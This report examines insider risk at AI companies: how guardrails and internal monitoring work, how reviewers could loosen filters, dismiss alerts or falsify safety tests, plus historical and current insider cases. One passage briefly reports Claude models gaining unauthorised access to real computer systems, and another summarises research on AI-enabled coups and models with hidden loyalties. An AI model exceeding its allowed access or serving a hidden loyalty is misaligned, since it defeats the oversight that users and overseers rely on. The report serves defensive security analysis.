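# Insider risk at AI companies: vetting the people who check safety guardrails and internal monitoring

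## What is insider risk, and who checks an AI system's guardrails?

Insider risk is the likelihood and severity of harm caused by someone with legitimate access to an organisation, whether they act deliberately, under pressure or carelessly. Banks, armed forces and nuclear plants have dealt with it for decades, and companies that build large AI models now face a version of it. Their models can help with dangerous work, such as writing malicious software or making a chemical weapon, so the companies use guardrails, which are any measures that limit what a model will do, or for whom.

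People write the rules behind these guardrails, attack the models to find weaknesses, read suspicious conversations and close accounts. A guardrail reviewer is anyone whose job is to test, adjust, approve or enforce guardrails, whether as an employee, a contractor or an outside evaluator. Other people run the company's internal monitoring, which watches its own staff and AI agents. Both groups need access that most of their colleagues lack. Insider risk is a current concern. Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) reports that in October 2026 US authorities arrested an employee of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

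### What counts as an insider

Security specialists disagree about who counts as an insider. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the word only for someone who betrays an organisation's trust through conduct that could do harm. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), applies it much more broadly, to anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources.

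A company of 2,000 loyal and careful people has no insiders under Martin and Mercer's definition, while CISA's definition counts all 2,000, plus everyone who has left and the repair technician with a badge. CISA uses a separate term, "insider threat", for the potential for an insider to use access or understanding to harm the organisation. The wider definition is more useful for guardrail work because a company must grant access before it can know who will abuse it. In this report, an insider is therefore a person to whom an organisation has given legitimate access to its premises, systems, information or people.

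CISA's wording covers only harm to the organisation itself. A guardrail reviewer who lets a dangerous user through may seriously harm people outside the company while doing the company little harm, so insider risk at an AI company has to include harm to outsiders.

Martin and Mercer treat risk as the amount of harm likely to arise if nobody takes further action, which depends on both likelihood and severity. A one-in-ten-thousand chance that an engineer copies a whole model may be a larger risk than a one-in-ten chance that a manager leaks a price list. Some authors, including Martin and Mercer, now also call AI systems insiders, but here the word refers only to people.

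### Four kinds of insider

Insiders differ in why they cause harm and in when they turn. Four kinds matter for what follows, each with an invented example:

- A malicious insider means to do harm, for gain or out of grievance. An analyst whom the company passed over for promotion leaks the list of weaknesses that testers found in a model.
- A coerced insider acts under outside pressure. A foreign security service threatens an engineer's parents until she copies files for it.
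- A careless insider means no harm. A reviewer leaves a memory stick full of users' conversations on a train.
- A planted insider joins under a false identity with hostile aims. An applicant gets the job with someone else's papers and works for a criminal group from the first day.

These types of insider can overlap in practice. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a preprint of the same article, describes insiders by five characteristics: how deliberately they act, how far an outsider directs them, how well they hide their actions, whether they formed the harmful intention before or after joining, and how much access they have. Most of these are matters of degree. A malicious insider who starts by taking a bribe may later be coerced into continuing because the briber threatens exposure. CISA also distinguishes negligent employees, who know a rule and ignore it, from those who make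 a mistake such as mistyping an email address.

Martin and Mercer observe that most known human insiders became active after they joined, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Even perfect pre-employment vetting would therefore miss most of them. Martin and Mercer also observe that insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside actor, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them.

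Martin and Mercer also use a widely accepted model that breaks trustworthiness into benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. The model helps explain why careless insiders are easy to forget. They may have good intentions and integrity, and a search of their past for crimes or foreign ties would find nothing. Their weakness is in competence or consistency, which show mainly at work.

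### One dangerous request, layer by layer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains its guardrails in some detail in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Suppose a user wants to attack a hospital and asks Claude to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay.

Much of the work happens before a user types anything. Anthropic's Safeguards team writes the usage policy and agrees with the training teams on what Claude should decline. Outside experts in fields such as terrorism and child safety then test the policy with difficult prompts. Before release, the company tests how much a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it runs some of these tests with government bodies and private firms. It publishes results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, such as Anthropic's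 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

The first barrier to the request is Claude's training, which teaches it to recognise and decline attempts to produce malicious code. This will usually stop a request as blunt as this one. But a model can misjudge a request, so Anthropic does not rely on training alone.

Anthropic's filters, which it calls classifiers, are separate Claude models that run alongside the conversation and each look for one type of harm in real time. They check both what goes into the model and what comes out. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that guides the model's answers) to steer the response away from harm. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the response altogether. With Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, the less capable Opus 4.8 takes over when the cyber classifiers fire.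 The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, so they must use little compute. They also must not block too many harmless customers, so someone has to decide how strict they should be.

Account monitoring covers more than a single message. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, a technique it calls hierarchical summarisation, to find conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate. Its threat-intelligence staff also compare an account's activity with typical usage and with outside reports of criminal campaigns. If our user's refused request is part of a longer pattern, account monitoring should reveal it.

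People then review what the automated systems flag. In an older statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, Anthropic said that human reviewers decide edge cases and audit the automated systems. Its newer job advertisements describe the daily work. According to *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), which Anthropic first advertised in July 2026, the analyst reviews flagged content and accounts, makes and documents enforcement decisions, escalates novel, ambiguous or severe cases, and gives feedback to the people who design the policy.

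Enforcement can mean a warning or, in severe cases, closing the account. Anthropic also has defences against fraudulent new accounts, since a banned user may try to open another. The analyst's findings can then inform the policy, training and filters, so her judgement can affect later requests too.

Machines handle nearly all the cases in this sequence. People review only the ones that the machines could not settle or that looked worst, so they exercise discretion where a wrong decision would do the most harm. Anthropic is hiring for this work. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at the company in July 2026 for roles that guard against misuse, including analysts for chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime.

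### Watching the company's own staff and agents

The layers above face outwards, towards customers. Internal monitoring faces inwards. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator*, another job advertisement, gives a fair picture of how it works. The investigator starts with alerts from detection tools and with activity logs, and three types of system supply much of the material:

- Security information and event management (SIEM) gathers logs from many computers in one place.
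- Data loss prevention (DLP) looks for sensitive files on their way out, by email or on a removable drive for instance.
- User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) compares what an account does with its normal pattern.

Say an engineer downloads far more files in one night than he usually does in a month, and the behaviour tool raises an alert. The investigator checks the logs to see which files they were and where they went, brings in the legal and human-resources departments, and may interview the engineer, who may simply have had a deadline. Anthropic asks for investigators who are equally comfortable with log data and sensitive interviews. That seems right, because logs can show that a file moved but rarely show why. The investigator also watches for outsiders who target employees, which matters most for coerced insiders, since they may be victims before they do anything wrong.

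AI agents complicate insider risk because they need accounts and permissions, much as employees do. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* reports one security executive's advice to give agents the controls that already exist for people: narrow permissions, access that ends when the task is over, and continuous analysis of behaviour. Whether or not laboratories follow this advice, people have to set the agents' permissions and read the alerts, and those people are insiders too.

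### Who can see, change and decide what

People in six roles do most of this work. A red-teamer attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access inside an AI company to examine its models and safety work. Most of the duties listed for the engineer, the reviewer and the insider-risk analyst come from Anthropic's documents. The limits on their access, and most of the details listed for the contractor and the embedded evaluator, are inferred from the nature of the work, and arrangements will differ between companies.

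| Role | Can see | Can change | Can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards engineer | How the filters work, how often they err, samples of flagged traffic | The filters and the detection and enforcement systems | Which technical fix to build; a senior colleague probably approves major changes |
| Red-teamer | Models before release, and the weaknesses that testing turns up | Usually nothing in the live product; findings prompt others to change it | What to try, and how serious a finding is |
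| Reviewer of flagged conversations | Flagged content, account histories, patterns in usage data | The status of an account; examples that help to tune the filters | Whether a use breaks the policy, and which cases to pass upwards |
| Contractor | The batch of prompts and answers in the assigned task | Ratings or sample answers that go into training | Whether an answer is acceptable under written instructions |
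| Embedded evaluator | Models, test results and safety work, as the agreement allows | Probably nothing directly | What to conclude, and what to report within the agreement |
| Insider-risk analyst | Staff activity logs, alerts, interview records | Indicators and processes for detecting insider risk | Which alerts to pursue; discipline probably rests with managers, HR and lawyers |

No single role in the table gives someone control over the whole system. The reviewer can let an account stay active but probably cannot rewrite a filter, and the engineer who can rewrite the filter has little reason to read a colleague's interview record. This division is partly a deliberate security measure and partly a result of how large companies split up work. On a small team, one person may hold two or three of these roles.

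Contractors are easy to overlook. Martin and Mercer write that the people who fine-tune models (adjust them through further training) for many technology companies tend to be badly paid gig workers "whose ethical values are largely unknown". They cite a 2023 *Time* article about Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour making ChatGPT less toxic. By comparison, Anthropic offers its cyber enforcement analyst $245,000 to $285,000 a year. Martin and Mercer's point is that a company may know very little about people whose judgements shape what a model will refuse. Low pay does not make anyone disloyal, and they do not claim that it does.

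### Weights, least privilege and the two-person rule

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model on other machines. On Anthropic's servers, the ransomware request is subject to classifiers, account monitoring and an analyst who can close the account. None of these safeguards are part of the weights, so a thief's copy retains only the trained refusal, which further training can weaken. A corrupt enforcement decision helps one user until somebody notices, but copied weights cannot be recalled.

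The first rule of access is therefore least privilege, which means that each person gets only the access the job needs. An analyst who reviews cyber cases needs flagged conversations about hacking, but she does not need the model's weights and may not need the nuclear cases. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2026) lists controlling and tracking access among the features of an effective programme, because it limits both deliberate and accidental harm. Least privilege is hard to maintain. Insiders typically acquire more access than their role gave them, as Martin and Mercer observe, so companies need to remove excess permissions regularly. Narrow access can also hinder investigations, because an investigator who sees only one part of the traffic may miss a pattern that runs across several.

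Under the two-person rule, a sensitive action needs the approval of a second authorised person. For example, an engineer who wants to loosen a filter must first get a colleague to agree. This catches mistakes as well as sabotage. It also gives some protection to an insider who is being coerced, because she can truthfully say that she cannot do it alone. The rule fails if the two people collude, and it does little if the second approves everything without reading it. The second person must also understand the subject, and for some of the most dangerous subjects a company may employ only a handful of people who do.

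## Why could the people who check guardrails be a threat?

Guardrail reviewers need to know where the guardrails are weak to do their jobs. Some can also change the guardrails, and some can dismiss alerts that would expose misuse, including their own. A person with this knowledge and both kinds of access is better placed to cause harm than almost anyone outside the company.

A customer who asks Claude for ransomware does not know how strict the filters are, and each failed attempt leaves a record that may get his account closed. A red-teamer has already made similar attempts with permission and kept notes on what worked. A safeguards engineer can change the filter itself. An enforcement analyst can open the flagged account, falsely record that the user is a legitimate security researcher, and close the case.

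Knowledge is the most widely shared of these advantages, and a company cannot take it back when someone resigns. Fewer people can change a guardrail, and a colleague will often see the change. The power to dismiss alerts is the most unusual, because in most organisations the person who might commit fraud does not also read the fraud reports. Someone who holds two of these powers poses a much greater risk than someone who holds one, because an engineer who loosens a filter is less likely to be caught if she also receives the alert about it.

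Reviewers could be a threat because their work gives them the opportunity to do harm, even if they are at least as honest as everyone else in the company. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service that wanted inside help would have good reason to approach them first.

### The harms that could follow

A reviewer who turned, or who gave in to pressure, could do six main kinds of harm:

- A tester tells an outside group which sorts of dangerous request still get through.
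- An engineer makes a filter less strict than the policy requires and describes the change as a cure for false alarms.
- An analyst marks an alert about a dangerous customer as harmless.
- An evaluator reports that a model gives little help with a dangerous task when in fact it gave a lot, and the company releases the model with weaker guardrails than it needs.
- A reviewer reads users' private conversations for his own purposes, or sells them. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers.
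- A tester uses a less restricted model for private ends. Testers may need such a version because a refusal does not reveal whether the model could have done the task. Anyone who has it does not need to defeat the missing guardrails.

Carelessness can produce most of these results too, as when a tired analyst clears the wrong account.

The harms differ in how far they spread and whether the company can undo them. Dismissing an alert helps one customer. Loosening a filter affects every user until someone restores it, and so does changing a model's standing instructions, as happened with xAI's chatbot Grok. A company can fix a leaked weakness, but only once it knows about the leak. A false test result may do the most damage, because senior people rely on it to decide whether to release a model and may have no second measurement to compare it with.

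### Why misuse looks like work

If someone in marketing asked an internal model how to make a nerve agent, the question alone would justify an investigation. A reviewer of chemical-weapons cases may read dozens of such questions in a day and type some of her own. Monitoring tools that compare an account's activity with its normal pattern can't easily detect misuse by her, because her normal activity already involves dangerous material. If the tool raises an alert each time, investigators will get too many false positives and will probably make it less sensitive for her team, so the people with the most dangerous access could end up being monitored the least closely.

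Decisions are harder still to check. Suppose an analyst decides 50 cases a day and makes honest mistakes in 2 per cent of them. In a month of 21 working days, she makes about 21 mistakes in 1,050 decisions, and chance alone will often move that number up or down by four or five. If she takes a bribe to clear one account a month, 21 mistakes become 22, a change nobody could detect in the statistics. A colleague who rechecks a random 5 per cent of her decisions has a one-in-twenty chance of opening the corrupt one, and if he does, she can call it a misjudgement.

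Some misuse cannot be passed off as part of the job. A reviewer has no professional reason to look up a former girlfriend's conversations when no case concerns her, or to copy a thousand files to a private drive. Misuse is hardest to detect where the job calls for judgement, and much easier where a rule can define which records a person needs.

AI companies are too young to have a long record of betrayals by insiders, but older institutions have one. Three American cases involve people who, like guardrail checkers, held protective jobs.

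### Robert Hanssen and the FBI's case files

Robert Hanssen spent most of his career at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) helping to catch spies, in Soviet counterintelligence. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he joined in January 1976 and began spying for Moscow in November 1979. He continued, with long breaks, until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to life imprisonment. He had given away thousands of pages of secret documents and the identities of dozens of human sources, and he contributed to the execution of at least three of those sources.

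Hanssen's jobs gave him his access. In New York he read Soviet espionage files for hours in a closed-file room that nobody monitored, and he later managed the office's counterintelligence database. In the 1980s he served twice in the headquarters unit that analysed Soviet intelligence, where he could learn about the FBI's most sensitive sources. He told the Inspector General's team that he found the second posting "overwhelmingly attractive" because of the access it gave him.

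Hanssen could check whether the FBI was investigating him, although he could not close an investigation. From 1995 he had a desk at the State Department with a computer connected to the FBI's case system, and he often searched it for his own name and address. In the spring of 1999 he came across the FBI's most important Russian espionage case, the search for a highly placed spy. Hanssen was the spy, but the FBI at the time suspected an officer of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Hanssen began selling secrets again that year, partly to protect the innocent officer by warning Moscow and partly because he was short of money.

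In the early 1990s, Hanssen broke into the computers of his colleagues and supervisors and read secret files. He then grew nervous and reported the break-in himself, saying he had done it to show that the FBI's computer security was poor. Nobody questioned him. If a colleague caught a red-teamer at an AI company with material he should not have, the red-teamer could give much the same explanation, and it would usually be true.

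Even so, Hanssen's case is weak evidence that such people are hard to catch. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General rejected the idea that he was a master spy. He deposited cash from Moscow in a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. The FBI's case system could record who had searched for what, but the FBI reviewed those records only after an allegation of wrongdoing. Hanssen had searched the system for his own address, which had no innocent explanation, and an audit would have singled him out.

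The FBI was reluctant to suspect that the leak came from its own staff. During its search for the spy, it did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its employees until information in late 2000 pointed to Hanssen. A safety team that sees itself as the company's conscience could be just as reluctant to suspect its own members.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) blames Bruce Ivins alone. He was a senior microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where he had worked with anthrax since 1980, largely on vaccines. He died of an overdose on 29 July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges,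 so no court tested the evidence against him.

If the department is right, the case fits the argument closely. Ivins created and kept a flask of spores known as RMR-1029, which investigators identified as the parent of the spores in the letters. Everyone with access to the cold room agreed that no colleague legitimately used the spores in the flask without his knowledge. He was among the few researchers in the country who could make spores of that purity.

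His expertise also brought him close to the investigation. In January 2002 he gave the FBI sketches and photographs suggesting that another researcher's anthrax resembled the spores in the letters. On 29 March he attended a meeting of institute scientists assisting the inquiry, where his supervisor explained what the genetic tests would look for and how to prepare samples. On 10 April he handed over a sample labelled as coming from his own stock. It contained none of the four mutations that linked RMR-1029 to the letters, although a sample from February did. The FBI's repository had rejected the February sample because it came in the wrong kind of tube, but an outside scientist had kept a duplicate, which the FBI obtained only in late 2006. The department took the April sample as a sign that Ivins had obstructed the inquiry, perhaps deliberately.

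An independent review requested by the FBI weakened parts of this account. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with RMR-1029 as the source but did not prove it, and some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently. The review also judged the genetic evidence that the disputed sample came from another source to be weaker than the department had stated. That finding bears directly on the alleged tampering, the part of the story that most resembles a falsified safety test.

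The National Research Council took no view on whether Ivins was guilty, and it did not examine the rest of the evidence, such as his unusual late nights alone in the laboratory before each mailing. The case therefore proves only that a person under suspicion can be present when experts plan the tests, not that Ivins abused that position.

A court-ordered panel of experts, mostly psychiatrists, concluded that his history of mental illness would have barred him from a secret-level clearance had the authorities known of it. He had named a former psychiatrist on his disclosure forms, but CBS News reports that background investigators never interviewed her. The Army granted him a clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and withdrew his access to the anthrax strain only in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house. A commentary in The Hospitalist, a medical publication,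 criticized the panel's work, warning that clinicians who also serve an investigation can be biased and that distasteful traits may persuade readers of a man's guilt.

The search for the mailer also harmed another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The FBI's interest in him became widely known in 2002, and it later ruled him out because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. Like the CIA officer in the Hanssen case, he was wrongly suspected. When investigators look for an insider among a small group of experts, there will often be several people who could have done it, and most or all of them will be innocent.

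### Surveillance staff at the NSA

Most abuse of privileged access is probably less dramatic than espionage or murder. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government, and its analysts can search large stores of private data. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) described 12 proven cases of deliberate misuse since the start of 2003.

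At least seven of the 12 cases involved a current or former partner. One woman found an unfamiliar foreign number in her husband's phone and used the agency's systems to collect its calls because she suspected an affair. Over about five years, one man listened to calls on nine telephone numbers used by women he had no official reason to monitor. A soldier searched for six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access to the system.

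The excuses show how easily people can describe misuse as duty. The soldier said he had wanted to practise. One employee, who routinely entered the numbers of foreigners she met socially, said she wanted to avoid "shady characters" and help the mission. Another said he had checked his girlfriend's number for security problems. In a case closer to legitimate work, an analyst who was properly studying a foreign target discovered that the target had a relative in the United States and searched for information about the relative too.

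How the cases came to light matters for AI companies. Five came out through the employees' own admissions or polygraphs, sometimes years later. One man reported in 2011, shortly before a polygraph, a search he had made in 2004. Another case came out because a woman suspected that her lover was listening to her calls. Reviews of the system's search records uncovered four, all in the same year as the misuse, and the soldier's was found after only four days. According to the letter, the employee's agency discovered one of the remaining two and the NSA's compliance office reported the other, but the letter doesn't explain what gave either employee away.

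The consequences were mild. Seven employees resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them, and the others received penalties that ranged from a written reprimand to loss of rank, pay or access. The NSA Office of the Inspector General recorded no prosecutions in civilian court and noted that the Justice Department had declined to prosecute in one case.

Twelve cases in more than ten years is a small number for a large agency, but it includes only people who were caught or who confessed. Almost half the cases came from confessions or polygraphs, so the search records alone would have given too low a figure. People who read flagged conversations at AI companies are in a similar position, except that an NSA analyst could direct a powerful system at a person of his choice, and a reviewer who sees only the conversations in her queue cannot. This risk therefore depends heavily on whether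 a company's tools limit reviewers to their queues.

### Executives and infrastructure engineers

There is a good case that this attention falls on the wrong people. Guardrail reviewers are few, many chose the work because they worry about AI misuse, and the company often requires them to record their decisions. An infrastructure engineer, who maintains the computers that run the models, has wider power. He may be able to access the model weights, users' conversations and the logs that would record his actions. If he can copy the model without its filters, he doesn't need to know where they are weak.

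A senior executive may be able to weaken safeguards without breaking any rule. She can order a filter loosened, release a model against the testers' advice or move a safety team's money elsewhere. The company would call it sabotage if an analyst secretly did something similar, but when an executive does it, it looks like a business decision and may well be one. Internal monitoring is of limited use here because the people who run it ultimately report to her. This objection is hard to dismiss, though it is based on how companies generally work rather than on a count of cases.

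In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took the concern about leaders much further in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, arguing that a small group could one day use AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. They think the most likely culprits are the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Their argument concerns future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack.

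They give three reasons why such systems would raise the danger. First, leaders could have a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them. Today a leader who wants to seize power needs many people to help, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems could do much of that work without objecting. Second, a model could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve all its users while secretly favouring one person or group, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. Third, a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

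Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They want governments to supervise the projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Their argument is a forecast that depends on AI with abilities well beyond a chatbot's. It still applies to guardrail reviewers, because somebody has to carry out those audits. An honest reviewer could stop an executive who wants a model with a hidden loyalty, but the executive could succeed if the reviewer is frightened or complicit. A company that treats its reviewers only as suspects may weaken one of its few checks on the people at the top.

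Strong beliefs about safety probably make a bribe less attractive to a reviewer, but they do not rule out other reasons to break the rules. Robert Hanssen seemed to his FBI colleagues to be a devout anti-Communist while he was spying for Moscow. The Justice Department believed that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks partly because the vaccine programme to which he had given his career was failing, and noted that the attacks revived it. If that is right, devotion to protective work was part of his motive. A reviewer who felt sure that the public underestimated a danger might be tempted to exaggerate a test result, or to leak a weakness as a warning.

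### Which roles the argument fits best

The argument applies most to safeguards engineers and enforcement analysts, because both know the weaknesses and have power over the filters or the alerts. The concern is greater in subjects such as biological weapons, where few colleagues can check the work. The concern also applies to insider-risk analysts, who could ignore an alert about a friend or an accomplice.

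Red-teamers and embedded evaluators mainly have knowledge of the guardrails, so the most serious harm they could do is to leak a weakness or misreport a test. A single contractor who rates answers could do little, but a group working together could affect what a model learns.

The argument mostly doesn't apply to infrastructure engineers and executives, because they can go around the guardrails or overrule them. They may still pose the larger risk, since risk depends as much on how severe the harm could be as on the opportunity to cause it. Among reviewers, those on small teams deserve the closest attention. If one person adjusts the filter for chemical weapons, reviews what it flags and writes the monthly report on how well it works, she has all three advantages, and her colleagues will learn about the filter's failures only from her.

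## What have insiders done at AI and technology companies so far?

Most of the publicly known insiders at technology companies took information, and most were engineers. Juries have convicted two people in the main cases. In the other cases, the evidence comes from prosecutors before a trial, a company suing a former employee, or a company explaining its own product's behaviour. Two incidents at Elon Musk's company xAI, in which employees changed the chatbot Grok's instructions, are closest to the harm a guardrail reviewer could do.

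### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, where he had worked as an engineer since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. Prosecutors describe these events:

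- From 24 to 30 September, someone using a chatbot account linked to Alfozan asked how to build and install an audio recorder, reach it remotely and encrypt its recordings.
- On about 28 September, Alfozan put a recorder in the back of the room's television, concealed in toilet paper.
- On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found it.
- On 5 October, he left a bag elsewhere in the office. Security staff found his wallet, his identity card and a second recorder inside.
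- On 9 October, the FBI arrested him and OpenAI fired him.

The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the dates for the first recorder. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) mentions the bag and reports that investigators connect the chatbot account to Alfozan's wife.

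Alfozan worked in the building, but the Department of Justice says he had no authority to enter that room or join meetings there. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with government. Cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates before anyone found the device, which suggests nobody was checking the footage for people who did not belong there.

Later filings suggest that the recording went on for longer than the complaint described. On 23 November, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors described dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. They said Alfozan had sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and used AI to transcribe some of them. His phone also held a photograph of what appeared to be confidential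 terms for a partnership with another company. *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, cites the Financial Times in reporting more than 160 hours of recordings and says that staff found the device in a routine check. A recorder placed on 28 September and found two days later could not have captured all of this. If the prosecutors' dates are right, the check exposed the recording only after it had gone on for weeks.

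Prosecutors also accuse Alfozan of looking for information with Codex, an OpenAI tool that the company's staff use for their work. According to Antena 3, he repeatedly asked it about OpenAI's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. He allegedly looked up a 9 September visit to OpenAI by ministry officials, then asked for internal context such as messages on Slack, the company's chat system. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays Fortune, adds that investigators reported access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs".

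It is not clear whether he bypassed any access controls. If Codex could draw only on documents already open to him, the company had given him more access than a product engineer needed. An assistant that searches every shared folder makes this old problem worse, because an employee can ask for information without knowing which document holds it or where that document is.

### Alfozan's Saudi contacts and the case in court

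The case drew so much attention mainly because of the employee's alleged contacts with Saudi officials. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a Justice Department memo arguing for his detention. Prosecutors wrote that he had frequently exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. The royal wanted him to join a new Saudi AI initiative and asked when he would leave OpenAI. He allegedly replied that he would stay until the shares in his pay package vested, or became his to keep. Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks", which included finding an apartment and a job for his wife.

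Alfozan held a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after his arrest. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that his lawyers told the court he was about to start parental leave and that immigration rules required his wife to leave the US by that date. The lawyers also said electronic devices found in his home monitored heat, water use and the family cat's litter box. He has been a permanent US resident since 2020 and was applying for citizenship.

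Much of this evidence is consistent with a man planning to change jobs. Some of the contacts were fairly open. The Saudi communications minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco in September, according to Antena 3, and the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer. The recordings are harder to explain. His lawyers have said he acted as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, a defence that mainly concerns his motive rather than whether he made them.

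OpenAI announced that its own models had helped it understand the device, work out where it came from and identify the employee who planted it. Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated” Recording Device In Office* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company has confirmed what the models contributed. In Cybernews' *OpenAI's spy device investigation faces expert skepticism*, the security adviser Adam Pilton argues that people probably did the key work and that OpenAI had a marketing motive for crediting its models. The public evidence supports his caution, because cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room and it takes little analysis to connect a recorder to a man whose identity card is in the same bag.

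His lawyer has responded to the spying claims by saying that prosecutors have charged him only under a federal recording law, the Indian newspaper Mint reported. He does not face charges of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. The indictment of 27 October also included only the recording offence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). To prove that offence, prosecutors must show that he deliberately intercepted conversations without permission, but not whom the recordings were for. Economic espionage is much harder to prove because prosecutors must show that the accused meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would do so.

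Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the whole bond, so Alfozan might lose nothing by fleeing. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Tse ordered his release on 24 November on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse told the hearing that the case did not, at that point, involve spying, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer.

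The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia. A judge was due to hear the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. If so, the company protected its files better than its conversations. According to Mint, its staff training had covered strangers who befriend employees, listen in cafés or offer money, but an employee can plant a recorder without approaching anyone.

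### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding's case is much more settled, because a jury has heard the evidence. Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and he worked on software for the data centres where it trains its AI models. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs for those systems.

Ding began copying confidential material to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year, according to the federal indictment. During that time he took a senior post at one Chinese technology company and founded another, without telling Google about either. He moved the files by an indirect route that Google's monitoring did not detect at the time. Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building, which made Ding appear to be at work.

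Google's systems detected a later upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Weeks later, Ding had resigned and held a one-way ticket to Beijing for the following week when Google learned that he had presented himself there as the head of his own company. Google searched his older network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier copying about 19 months after it began.

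A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Mint says he gave China thousands of pages of the material. But to convict him of espionage, the jury only had to find that he stole the secrets intending or knowing that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, not that he delivered them.

Google's old logs still showed the copying, but nobody had examined them closely enough to notice it. Its first interview also failed, because the investigator heard an innocent explanation and apparently had no other information to check it against. The FBI made the same mistake when it accepted Robert Hanssen's explanation for his computer break-in.

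### Twitter employees and critics of the Saudi government

Ding's theft mainly harmed his employer, but two Twitter employees put users at risk by misusing their access for Saudi Arabia. US prosecutors charged both men in November 2019, along with a Saudi businessman accused of acting as the go-between.

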